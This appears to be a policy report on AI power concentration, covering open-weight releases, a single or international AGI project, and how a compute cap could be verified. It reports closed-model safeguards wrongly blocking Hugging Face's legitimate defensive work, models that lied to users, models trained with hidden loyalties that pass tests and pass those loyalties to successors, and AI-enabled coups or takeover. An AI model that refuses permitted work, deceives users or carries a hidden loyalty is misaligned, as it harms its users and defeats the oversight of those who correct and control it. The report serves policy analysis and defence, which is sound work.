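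Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, expects AI assistants to become the main way people get information. A handful of companies would then decide what most of the world reads, so he wants many assistants built on open models, for the same reasons that a democracy needs many newspapers. He thinks warnings of catastrophe are premature because today's language models are far from human intelligence. His plan depends on companies continuing to publish their model weights. Meta did so for years, but Epoch AI lists Meta's April 2026 model, Muse Spark, as available only through an API.

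People can accept these writers' claims about power without accepting their claims about danger. The last two rows of the table cover writers who want to build defences, whose arguments come next.

| Writer | Claim about power | Claim about danger |
|---|---|---|
| Howard | Restriction creates a power gap that society cannot survive | Wide access helps defenders more than attackers |
| Andreessen | Incumbents want rules that keep rivals out | AI will not turn on people, and existing law can deal with misuse |
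| LeCun | A few companies would control information | Current systems are too limited to threaten humanity |
| Buterin | Central control is a grave risk in itself | Loss of control is also a grave risk |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Concentration creates single points of failure | Misuse is a real risk, but society can defend itself |

### Building defences instead

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, in his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". He wants society to speed up technologies that favour defenders over attackers. His examples include better indoor air filters, early detection of epidemics, more secure software and tools that help people judge disputed claims. He prefers defences that don't need central control, such as air filters, which protect people regardless of who made the pathogen and give their owners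 no power over others.

Unlike most open-source advocates, Buterin takes loss of control seriously. In January 2025 he suggested temporarily cutting the world's computing power as a last resort, using chips that would all stop together so that nobody could exempt a favoured company.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar case for "resilience", the capacity to absorb harm and keep functioning. They oppose non-proliferation, their term for any policy that limits how many people can obtain powerful AI, including licences, chip export controls and bans on open weights. They expect such policies to fail as training gets cheaper, leaving society unprepared because it relied on a single barrier. Also, if thousands of applications use one company's model, a single flaw in it exposes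 them all.

They propose protecting the targets of an attack instead. For biology, that means DNA screening and restrictions on dangerous materials, which work whether an attacker learned the method from AI or from a library. For computer security, they cite programs that have long found software flaws faster than people can. Attackers could download these tools freely, but so could defenders, who also knew their own systems better.

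In 2023, AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* argued that non-proliferation would gain "a few years" at most. The same writers' *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, reduces this to a few months. The shorter delay weakens the case for restriction, but it also leaves less time to build defences. The paper concedes that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and that the US government is bad at the patient, many-sided work that resilience requires. Unless somebody does that work, rejecting non-proliferation leaves society with neither the delay nor the defences.

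They also admit that open releases might make a superintelligent system harder to control, but they still cautiously recommend such releases and want governments to be ready to change course. Planning to change course is reasonable for rules about future models, but nobody can take back weights that have already been published.

The Hugging Face breach illustrates both sides. When the company investigated, the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified its work as an attack and blocked it, so it turned to open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, thinks the systems that stopped one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the research group SaferAI, calls that overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. The developer of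 a closed model could avoid the blocking Hugging Face encountered by giving vetted defenders a version with fewer safeguards, but the developer would then decide who counts as a defender.

### How much power a download gives

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argue that the risks of publishing some future models may outweigh the benefits. They recommend other ways to pursue the aims of open-sourcing, such as giving outside researchers deep access to closed models and giving the public a say in how companies develop AI. These alternatives can work, but whoever grants such access can usually withdraw it.

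Other critics reply that weights give people little power without the chips to run them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes and fits on one server with eight H100 chips, which rents for about $16 an hour at the earlier price. In December 2025, OpenAI had computing power equal to about 218,000 such servers. Someone who downloads the model can therefore run a copy or two, while a company of OpenAI's size could run hundreds of thousands to do research or write software.

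This is a good reply to anyone who expects open weights to make citizens the equals of large AI companies. It is much weaker against LeCun, whose concern is choice. Many firms can host an open model, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing, so users can leave a supplier they distrust. The reply does not address misuse either, because some attacks need only one copy of a model.

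Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, accepts that open release has done much good so far. He objects to letting a company decide alone to publish a model that could endanger everyone. Such a release is a unilateral use of power, even though it spreads capability. If several developers hold similar models, the most optimistic of them effectively decides for all. Withholding weights is easier to reverse than releasing them, since a developer can publish them later. But Howard's warning applies too, because a company or government might use the delay to gain a lead that nobody can undo.

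### The marginal-risk test

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to settle some of these disputes case by case. Its test assesses marginal risk, which is the risk that publishing model weights adds to what people could already do with closed models or older technology. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the test's six steps.

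Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an experiment that makes a good test case. The researchers used the open-weight model GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, to turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks. Firefox is open source, so a fix can appear in its public code before users receive the update.

| Step | Applied to the Firefox case |
|---|---|
| Specify the threat | A criminal reads a published repair and attacks users who do not have it yet |
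| Existing risk | Skilled attackers already do this, but it takes expertise and time |
| Existing defences | Updates close the hole once they arrive, and closed developers can ban customers who build exploits |
| Marginal risk | GLM-5.3 produced one-click exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each, and no provider can cut off its users |
| Difficulty of new defences | Firefox's developers could shorten the wait between publishing a repair and shipping it |
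| Uncertainty | The result covers one program, and nobody knows how many criminals would use the method |

Releasing GLM-5.3 did add risk, but faster updates would protect Firefox users against every model, including those people have already downloaded. Withholding GLM-5.3 would have helped only until another developer published an equally capable model. The case for a limit is stronger where owners update their software slowly or not at all, as with some hospital equipment.

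The test can miss risk that builds up over many releases. If each new model is 10 per cent more useful to attackers than the best one already available, every release looks harmless, but after ten releases the newest model is about 2.6 times as useful to them as the original. Regulators can prevent this by comparing each model with both its immediate predecessor and a fixed baseline from an earlier year. They should also repeat the comparison after release, because users may retrain the model or find better ways to use it.

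### How far behind open models are

| Source | What it measured | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability since January | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, models released January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

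In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 short tasks. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. The simulated network had no active defenders, so these results do not show that GLM-5.2 could break into a well-guarded company.

The true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimated a gap almost twice as large from private tests as from public ones. Developers are less likely to have seen the private tests' questions. AISI also warns that its result does not predict how soon open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest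 closed US models. Even so, a lag of about half a year leaves very little time to replace old software in hospitals and power stations.

### The biology trial

Biology offers better evidence on what AI adds, because researchers have run a randomized trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted harmless laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic code.

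Only four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, though that difference could be due to chance. A later analysis of the pooled results estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times.

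This result counts against the claim that the models of mid-2025 could turn most beginners into capable virologists, but it does not rule out a smaller effect. So few participants finished that a trial would have needed roughly 300 people in each group to reliably detect even a doubling of the completion rate. The trial also cannot show how much AI helps trained biologists, who are the more likely attackers, or how much newer models help anyone. Open models now score higher on Epoch AI's general index than the closed models of mid-2025 did, so a trial with current open models would be far more useful to regulators.

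### What one country can achieve

A national limit on open weights applies only to developers that the country can regulate, and most of the leading open models are Chinese. If the United States banned open weights, OpenAI and Google would stop publishing theirs, but Americans could still download Kimi or GLM. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* reports that independent testers found the Chinese models far easier to manipulate than American ones. A ban could therefore push users towards less secure models.

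A national limit can still delay the release of a model that is ahead of everything available. If an American developer wanted to publish a model whose hacking abilities were six months ahead of the best foreign open model's, withholding it would give defenders up to six months, whereas withholding a model no better than Kimi K3 would gain nothing. An effective national rule should therefore apply only to models that exceed the best open model anywhere in a specific dangerous ability. But the marginal-risk test needs a fixed baseline, and a country acting alone has to raise its limit whenever a foreign developer publishes something stronger.

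Governments could also act against companies that host dangerous models. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that controls can still work after publication if they target the right chokepoints. Ordering cloud companies to stop hosting a model would hinder people who have no chips, but not a gang with its own server. It would also give officials the power to take a lawful model away from everyone who rents computing.

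The Manhattan Institute instead proposes giving leading American companies the antitrust exemption they want for cooperating on security, on the condition that they publish capable open models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. This would spread access without publishing the strongest systems, though it would also invite lobbying over the standard for passing the evaluations.

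A lasting limit would need China's agreement. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, cautions against reading President Xi's praise of open source in July as a final decision, because the same speech called for AI to be secure and controllable. China also has reason to worry, because criminals can use a published model against Chinese hospitals as easily as against American ones. Four Chinese companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, account for most of the strong open models on Epoch AI's list, so an agreement could begin with few participants.

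## Judging a single national or international AGI project

Limits on open weights still leave several companies training frontier models, while centralization would go further and allow only one project to train them. The idea has some official support in the United States, where a commission that advises Congress on China called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how to make such a project safer, without taking a position on whether anyone should start one. Other proposals would put several governments in charge.

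### Four models

| Model | Who owns it | Who votes | Who gets access | What rivals may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National "Manhattan Project" | One government, probably with private contractors | Nobody; the president and officials decide, within laws and budgets that Congress sets | Whoever the government chooses | Domestic rivals may lose their chips; foreign ones can race |
| Laboratory like CERN | Member states | Member states, one vote each | Member states' scientists, and anyone who reads the results | Build their own |
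| Exclusive consortium | Member states | Member governments | Members, who share the benefits | Nothing, if the members can enforce their ban |
| Commercial body like Intelsat | Members, in proportion to investment | Members, weighted by their shares | Members who pay for the service | Outsiders may compete; members accept limits |

A government could set up a national project without nationalizing any company. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the distribution of materials and compel companies to accept defence contracts. The government could end everyone else's frontier training without passing a ban by claiming most of the available computing power. It is unclear whether the Act would allow this without the agreement of Congress and the courts.

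CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has no monopoly. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results generally available. That suits physics, but an AGI laboratory that published everything would let anyone with enough chips use its methods. If it kept them secret, it would be closer to an exclusive consortium than to CERN.

In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. This would do the most to end an AI race, but there would be no second project to check the consortium's claims.

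### The satellite precedent

Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, published *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* in 2025. The paper recommends Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, as a model because AGI, like satellite communication, will probably have mostly commercial uses.

The United States had the technology to build the network alone, but chose to work with allies, mainly to win influence in poorer countries during the Cold War and partly to prevent a private monopoly by the telephone company AT&T. Under the 1964 agreements, members invested capital and paid for the service, and received a return on their investment and free access to technical information. The United States started with 60.1 per cent of the votes and could never fall below 50.5 per cent, but fourteen kinds of important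 decision needed another 12.5 per cent from other members. For some of these, including budgets and launches, only 8.5 per cent was needed from other members after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held that much, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them indefinitely.

The Intelsat satellite network covered every inhabited continent by 1969. In 1973 new agreements capped the American share at 40 per cent. American negotiators had expected to lose influence as other countries caught up, and accepted that loss in return for control over the early decisions. A country that expects AGI to widen its lead would have much less reason to make that trade.

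Intelsat also had no need to stop outsiders from building rival networks. The Soviet Union launched one in 1971, but it stayed small and did not endanger Intelsat's members. A rival AGI project, however, might endanger everyone. A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* on the Effective Altruism Forum doubts that a multilateral project could keep its technology from spreading, and thinks this failure alone might make the project undesirable.

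### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the precedent into a detailed plan. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Members would need the project's approval to train a model using more than 10^27 operations. At the price assumed in earlier sections, a run of that size costs about $1.4 billion, so most private AI work could continue.

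The United States would own 52 per cent, and the other founders would share 15 per cent. Countries in good standing, meaning those that had neither trained such models without permission nor attacked members, would share 10 per cent. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies would get no votes. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

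A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Any four of the other eight founders could therefore block the United States. However, the draft treaty that accompanies the plan requires only two-thirds of the votes. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, the United States would have 52 of the 77 remaining voting shares, or 67.5 per cent, which would be enough to make major decisions alone under that treaty.

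The plan also has physical safeguards. The leaders of every founding country could shut down the project's data centres, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, which nobody could unlock without two-thirds of the founders. These measures are stronger than a voting rule because they would still work if a member broke the treaty. But the founders have to unlock a model before anyone can use it, and half the data centres would be in the United States. Splitting the weights would stop anyone from stealing a stored copy, but it might not stop them from seizing a model that was already running.

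The nine founding countries have about 9 per cent of the world's population. Forethought calls the small membership unjust to most people but possibly the only feasible way to limit American control. The treaty would be temporary, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. By then, members might have little leverage over whoever controlled the AGI.

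Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of its contents as unfinished research that Forethought does not plan to continue. One proposal in the series would restrict only the most dangerous abilities, especially the ability to do AI research, and let other development proceed. This would concentrate less power than a single AGI project would, if it is technically possible to separate those abilities from the rest.

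### One Western project or several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) is the most careful comparison of one project with several, covering racing, the security of model weights, and the concentration of power.

A single project would reduce racing between Western companies, though teams inside it might still compete. But regulation could also slow a race between separate companies, and competition sometimes improves safety because companies scrutinize their rivals and want to look more responsible than them. Altman's promise to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators is a modest example.

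A single project could either reduce or intensify racing with China. Pooling computing power could enlarge the American lead, which would leave more time to pause at a dangerous moment. Together, the five developers listed at the start of the report had about 3.5 times as much computing power as OpenAI alone. If the compute used in the largest training runs keeps growing fourfold a year, pooling would bring a one-time gain worth about eleven months of growth, provided that the project stopped serving the companies' customers. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could offset some of that gain. China might also centralize its own development, try harder to steal models or blockade Taiwan. Politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China might find it harder to pause.

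A single project would have fewer security systems to defend than several would, and more help from the government. It would also attract more determined attacks, perhaps earlier, and a very large project might have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones. Hadshar and Davidson expect that fewer criminals or small states could steal the single project's model weights, but that China, which has large resources and a strong motive, might still succeed. They think the government could instead require or provide strong security at several companies.

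A critic on an AI safety forum replied that a thief can choose the least secure company. In his example, a thief has a 50 per cent chance of stealing from a single project. If the thief instead has a 33 per cent chance against each of three companies, the chance of at least one theft is about 70 per cent. Assuming the attempts are independent, each company would have to keep its own risk below about 21 per cent for the three together to be safer than the single project. A government that preferred several projects would therefore need a strict minimum security standard for all of them.

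Hadshar and Davidson treat power as the deciding factor. A single project would have no rival with the expertise to expose its misconduct, and no competitor to force it to sell its best models widely and cheaply. It would also become more closely tied to the government, because the president and senior officials can give one project more attention than they could give several. Rules could require the project to sell access or ban it from lobbying. But a company with rivals sells access to avoid losing customers, while a monopoly would do so only because of a policy that somebody could reverse.

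One paper tentatively concludes that centralization would probably do more harm than good. It concludes with more confidence that getting a good version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. A well-governed single project would be better than several badly regulated ones, but governing one project well and regulating several well both depend on a competent government.

They also reject the claim that centralization is inevitable. Rising training costs will reduce the number of projects, but two can survive if their combined revenue is more than twice the cost of training a model. For example, if a model costs $100 billion to train and the market is worth $250 billion a year, two equal competitors would each earn $125 billion. Governments can also get involved through contracts and partnerships without merging the companies.

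### More projects, more chances to fail

The critic's main objection was that every AGI project is another draw from Bostrom's urn. If each project independently has a 5 per cent chance of producing a catastrophically misaligned system, the chance that at least one does is 14 per cent with three projects and 26 per cent with six. He argued that an aligned system finished three months earlier would not protect people much, because destruction is easier than defence.

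One counterargument is that more projects also mean more attempts to solve alignment. One responsible company could share a solution or prove that ordinary training methods are dangerous. If each project had an independent 40 per cent chance of solving alignment, the chance that at least one of two projects would succeed is 64 per cent.

| | One project | Two projects | Five projects |
|---|---|---|---|
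| At least one succeeds | 40% | 64% | 92% |
| All succeed | 40% | 16% | 1% |

Five projects are much better than one if a single success can protect everybody, but much worse if a single failure can destroy everybody. The difference shrinks if the projects use similar methods, because their outcomes are then not independent.

One of the authors thought that a single good project could save the rest for the next few years, but that this might reverse once AI could design world-ending weapons. The critic doubted that companies would give competitors a valuable solution. He later pointed out that many customers, including himself, had switched to more capable models that blatantly lied. The author agreed that this weakened the case for relying on customers, and had also become more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also better than six. That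 position would support merging some developers, an option few participants in this debate discuss.

Hadshar and Davidson admit that their conclusion depends partly on their low estimate of the chance of doom from misaligned AI, which they put below 10 per cent. Suppose that a single project cuts the risk of AI takeover by a fifth but adds 3 percentage points to the risk of permanent dictatorship, and that both outcomes are equally bad. The project then breaks even if the takeover risk without it is 15 per cent. If that risk is 10 per cent, the project removes only 2 points and makes matters worse, but if it is 40 per cent, the project removes 8 points and is clearly worthwhile.

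They also doubt that centralization would reduce the takeover risk much, because it might intensify the race with China. Besides showing that the risk is high, a pessimist about alignment therefore has to explain why the single project would slow down and what would keep its directors from rushing.

### One body for the riskiest step

A compromise would centralize only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns general abilities from huge amounts of data. A public body would pre-train models and test them for catastrophic risks. Several private companies would then adapt the models and compete to sell products built on them. The public body would not be allowed to sell services, advertise or lobby.

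This would end the race within the West to train larger models while leaving customers a choice of supplier. It would also keep the central body from charging the public monopoly prices or using its profits to influence politics. But developers now also use a great deal of compute in later stages of training, so a company could add dangerous abilities to a model that the body had judged safe. The licence would have to limit that later training or require another test.

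A more serious weakness is that the central body would get each model before anyone else. To test whether a model could automate AI research, the body's staff would have to train it to do that research, the ability they could most easily use to extend their lead. They might also delay access for a company they disliked. Companies would need an enforceable right to receive each approved model at the same time and on equal terms.

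The other proposed option is to keep several projects but require a central body's approval before any of them trains a much more capable model. This is essentially licensing, although the forum critic said such close regulation amounts to centralization.

### How a lead becomes control

A lead of a few months could become decisive through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the example of a thirtyfold acceleration. At that rate, a developer two months ahead could complete five years' worth of ordinary research before its rival reached the same starting point. Actual progress might be much slower, because experiments need chips and time even if AI systems do the research.

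*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how such a lead could let a small group seize control of a state. Past dictators needed soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom could refuse to help. AI systems that replace these people could remove that check, especially if developers train the systems to obey one leader. The group could also keep the strongest systems for itself and use them to plan a coup, design weapons or break into military networks.

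A developer could train a model with a secret loyalty, so that it behaves normally in tests but serves one person when an opportunity arises. If that model helps train its successors, it could give them the same loyalty. A government might then put these systems into its army and ministries without knowing whom they would obey. Competing developers could examine one another's models for such loyalties, while a single project would leave fewer outsiders with the skill to find them.

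A LessWrong reader of *AI-enabled coups* adds that a coup would probably also help a misaligned AI, because the plotters would have to trust their AI systems with real power and could not easily use other people to supervise them. Measures against coups may therefore also reduce the risk of losing control of AI, which weakens the argument that safety requires people to accept more concentrated power.

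### A ruler by default

Keeping several projects may not prevent one of them from becoming dominant. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government, even if nobody intended it. If the project can align its systems, its board decides whom they obey. If an intelligence explosion follows, these systems could soon be able to automate the economy, disarm other states and stop anyone else from building a rival. The project might choose to share power, but other people would depend on that choice.

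This outcome requires rapid progress that lasts long enough and depends little on outsiders. A project that relies on foreign chip factories, for example, can be pressured from abroad. Forethought considers a private company the least likely to rule, because its own government has far more force and can step in. The US government showed that it will intervene when it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models. A government project would face no such check at home, and an alliance that included the main chip-producing countries would have fewer opponents abroad.

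The argument therefore supports some public control over the leading company, but it also implies that a purely national project would be more dangerous. Forethought prefers a temporary coalition of democracies, in which other members can resist a government that turns authoritarian. Each member country would have a fixed, weighted vote, so that none could gain votes by creating large numbers of digital citizens. States outside the coalition would receive benefits and guarantees of their sovereignty, to give them less reason to steal the model or attack the coalition's data centres.

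Another response is to keep the winner's lead small. Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring the leader to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more chips. If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, rivals would be about eleven months behind. If an intelligence explosion made algorithms 100,000 times more efficient in a year, the same rule would leave them less than eleven weeks behind. But each sale would create another place from which the weights could be stolen, and rivals would still need enough chips to use what they bought.

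### Safety features that limit accidents or power

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven features for a US government project. Most of them affect the concentration of power, although the report explicitly leaves that topic out of its scope.

| Feature | How it limits accidents | How far it limits power |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Staff report dangerous abilities quickly and can dissent safely | Little, because reports go to the project's leaders and the president |
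| Pause protocols | Any worried technician can halt a training run | Little, because plotters can use a model that already exists |
| Board oversight | Experts must approve large training runs and new internal uses | Partly, because Congress gives the board a binding veto, but only over technical safety |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Separate teams check the rules and estimate the danger | Most, if auditors can demand records and report to Congress |
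| Geopolitics division | Accurate intelligence prevents a needless race | Partly, because it must prepare for a coup inside the project |
| Verification project | Governments can check an agreement to slow down | Partly, by making limits on states enforceable |
| Plan for automated research | A cap on acceleration gives people time to supervise | Partly, because a lead grows more slowly |

The board's veto would restrict the project's leaders less than it seems to. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board to technical safety so that it does not become too powerful. But if a president wanted to use a reliable, well-tested model to spy on opponents, the board would have no grounds to object.

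The proposed audit could catch such abuse. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general, an official who can demand documents, hear whistleblowers and report to Congress. But presidents can remove inspectors general, and President Trump dismissed about 17 in one night in January 2025.

The plan for responding to an internal coup includes emergency shutdowns or military intervention, which would help against disloyal employees. But a president who led the coup would command the military and could influence the officials responsible for the response. To limit power at the top, the project would need permanent records of how everyone uses its strongest models, more than one person's consent for sensitive uses, and outside experts who search the models for secret loyalties. Those experts would need access from the start, because a model with a secret loyalty could otherwise help train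 its successor before they arrived.

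## How intrusive enforcement of a pause or compute cap must be

Governments could agree that nobody may build the strongest AI, instead of handing it to one project. They could pause frontier training or set a compute cap, which limits how much computing anyone may use to train a model. Either policy would prevent anyone from ruling through a superior AI system, but someone would have to check that everyone complied.

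Inspectors would have to verify that nobody runs a hidden data centre, that the declared ones train nothing above the cap, and that researchers are not finding ways to build equally dangerous models with less computing power. Satellites can do much of the search for hidden data centres without anyone's permission. Checking the declared ones requires instruments or people inside private buildings, and checking the research requires finding out what scientists are working on.

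### The MIRI draft

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose leaders expect superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles that would stop general AI from advancing, potentially for decades. Companies could keep running existing models, and an international technical body could exempt safe uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

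| Activity | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10^22 operations | No approval |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Approval in advance, and monitoring |
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of models that predate the treaty | Banned above 10^23 operations |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster | Registration, and a monitored site |

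These limits are low. At the rental price assumed earlier, a run of 10^22 operations costs about $14,000. The ban would start at a tenth of the trigger in the Sanders–Casar bill. Scher and colleagues set it that low partly to allow for better algorithms.

The 16-chip limit follows from the training limits. The draft assumes that each chip runs about two and a half times as fast as in the earlier examples. At that speed, 16 H100s take a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals would have anything to register.

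### A university and a company under inspection

A computer science department with 64 H100s and a cloud company with 20,000 in a data centre would both be above the 16-chip limit.

| | University | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed to reach the 10^24 cap | About six months | About 14 hours |
| Register, updated every 90 days | Location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips, and how they connect | The same |
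| Where the chips stand | Probably moved to a shared, monitored site that staff use remotely | Where they are now |
| What inspectors see every day | Cameras on the racks, power use, network traffic, a declaration of each job | The same, probably with inspectors always on site |
| What they see before a run of 10^22 to 10^24 operations | All the code and training data, and later the model itself if they ask | The same |
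| Moving or scrapping a chip | 14 days' notice and approval for a move; supervised destruction | The same |

If the department trained a small medical model with 10^21 operations, it would need no approval, although monitors would still watch the chips. Training a language model with 5 × 10^22 operations would take the department nine days. An American and a Chinese inspector would first have to check that the code used only techniques from an official list, and then both approve the run in writing, on site. Inspectors could not take storage devices away, and the site would have to log their access to the data, which might include patients' records.

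The company could break the cap overnight, so monthly inspections would be nearly useless. This is why the draft requires continuous monitoring and would have chips switched off wherever the technical body could not tell what they were doing.

A less invasive check may be available for companies that only run finished models. Training needs far more data to flow between chips than answering text questions does. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and allowing only slow connections between the groups. Inspectors could then check the cables without seeing any code. But the slow connections might rule out image and video services, and a new training method that needed less communication could defeat the check.

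### Finding what nobody declared

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate a data centre with 10,000 H100s. The researchers are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect one with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The university's chips use about 45 kilowatts, which would not stand out on a campus. One article of the draft gives countries 120 days to register every covered cluster, but according to the draft's appendix, the search for the smallest ones is expected to last up to two years.

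| Method | What it can find | Readiness | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Large data centres, though not whether they do AI work | Under a year | Low, since nobody enters a building |
| Power data | Sites with very high consumption | Usable now for large sites | Low for large sites; high if officials need readings from ordinary buildings |
| On-site inspection | The number of chips and signs of tampering | Under a year | High, with foreign inspectors in private buildings |
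| Interviews | Secret projects and forbidden research | Under a year | Falls on individual scientists and technicians |
| Whistleblowers | Anything that staff know about | Under a year | Low for the public, but dangerous for the informant |
| Intelligence agencies | Hidden sites, purchases and people | Already at work | Hard to measure, because the targets neither know nor consent |

Scher and Thiergart's estimates of under a year assume strong political support. They also conclude that most of the methods they survey need years of research. Physical access can often replace the missing technology, so a treaty signed soon would rely heavily on people visiting server rooms. Secure devices built into chips could make many of those visits unnecessary, but Scher and colleagues expect the devices to take another two to five years.

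A site with 100,000 H100s uses about 130 megawatts, as much as a small city, and its transmission lines are visible even on public satellite images. But power data also has a limit, because a state could hide some of that demand by generating its own electricity. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) adds that detecting smaller violations would require more precise energy monitoring. It also notes that states could promise not to obstruct one another's satellites, as they did in nuclear arms treaties.

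A secret project is harder to hide from the people who work on it than from satellites, because even a small data centre needs builders, suppliers and engineers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes letting employees confidentially read some of the claims their employer makes to inspectors, so that anyone who knows a claim is false can report it. This costs little and exposes no secrets to foreigners, but it works only if staff trust the protection they are offered. The MIRI draft would give informants and their families asylum abroad, which may matter more than a promise of legal protection from the government they have accused.

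The same paper notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. States with weak intelligence agencies would have to rely on what states with strong ones chose to tell them. In an AI treaty, that would give the United States and China a large say over who came under suspicion.

### What chemical weapons inspectors may see

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, offers a milder model. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of a suspected site in another member state. Under "managed access", the host controls what the inspectors see. It may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying.

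Managed access suits chemistry because a forbidden substance leaves traces that a narrow test can find. A training run may leave only files, which the operator can delete or copy elsewhere. The convention also lets the host keep inspectors outside the site's perimeter for up to 108 hours after they reach the country, which is long enough for the company in the example to complete seven runs at the cap.

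Scher and colleagues therefore shorten the wait to 24 hours and let officials search people and vehicles leaving the site. Their draft still allows managed access. Military and intelligence data centres could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors, though rivals would probably suspect those sites most.

The draft makes inspections much easier to block than the convention does. The convention's executive council can stop a challenge inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it. Under the draft, an inspection needs the consent of every member of an executive council that at first consists of the United States and China. Either country could therefore refuse an inspection of its own territory, leaving the other to rely on its intelligence agencies. Even the convention's stronger rule may achieve little, since no member requested a challenge inspection in the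 convention's first 25 years.

### Enforcement by two governments

The draft's first enforcement measures are trade restrictions, sanctions and visa bans. If these fail, or if there is no time for them, a member may sabotage a project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its hardware. A single state can decide to do this on "credible evidence", and the others agree not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. The executive council reviews the attack afterwards. Because the council decides by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

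Countries that never signed could also be attacked. A member leaving the treaty would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its covered chips and the machines for making more. The treaty has no end date, and both powers must agree to amend it, so either could keep the restrictions in force long after the danger had passed. An expiry date would prevent this, but it would also give states a reason to prepare for a race on the day the treaty lapsed.

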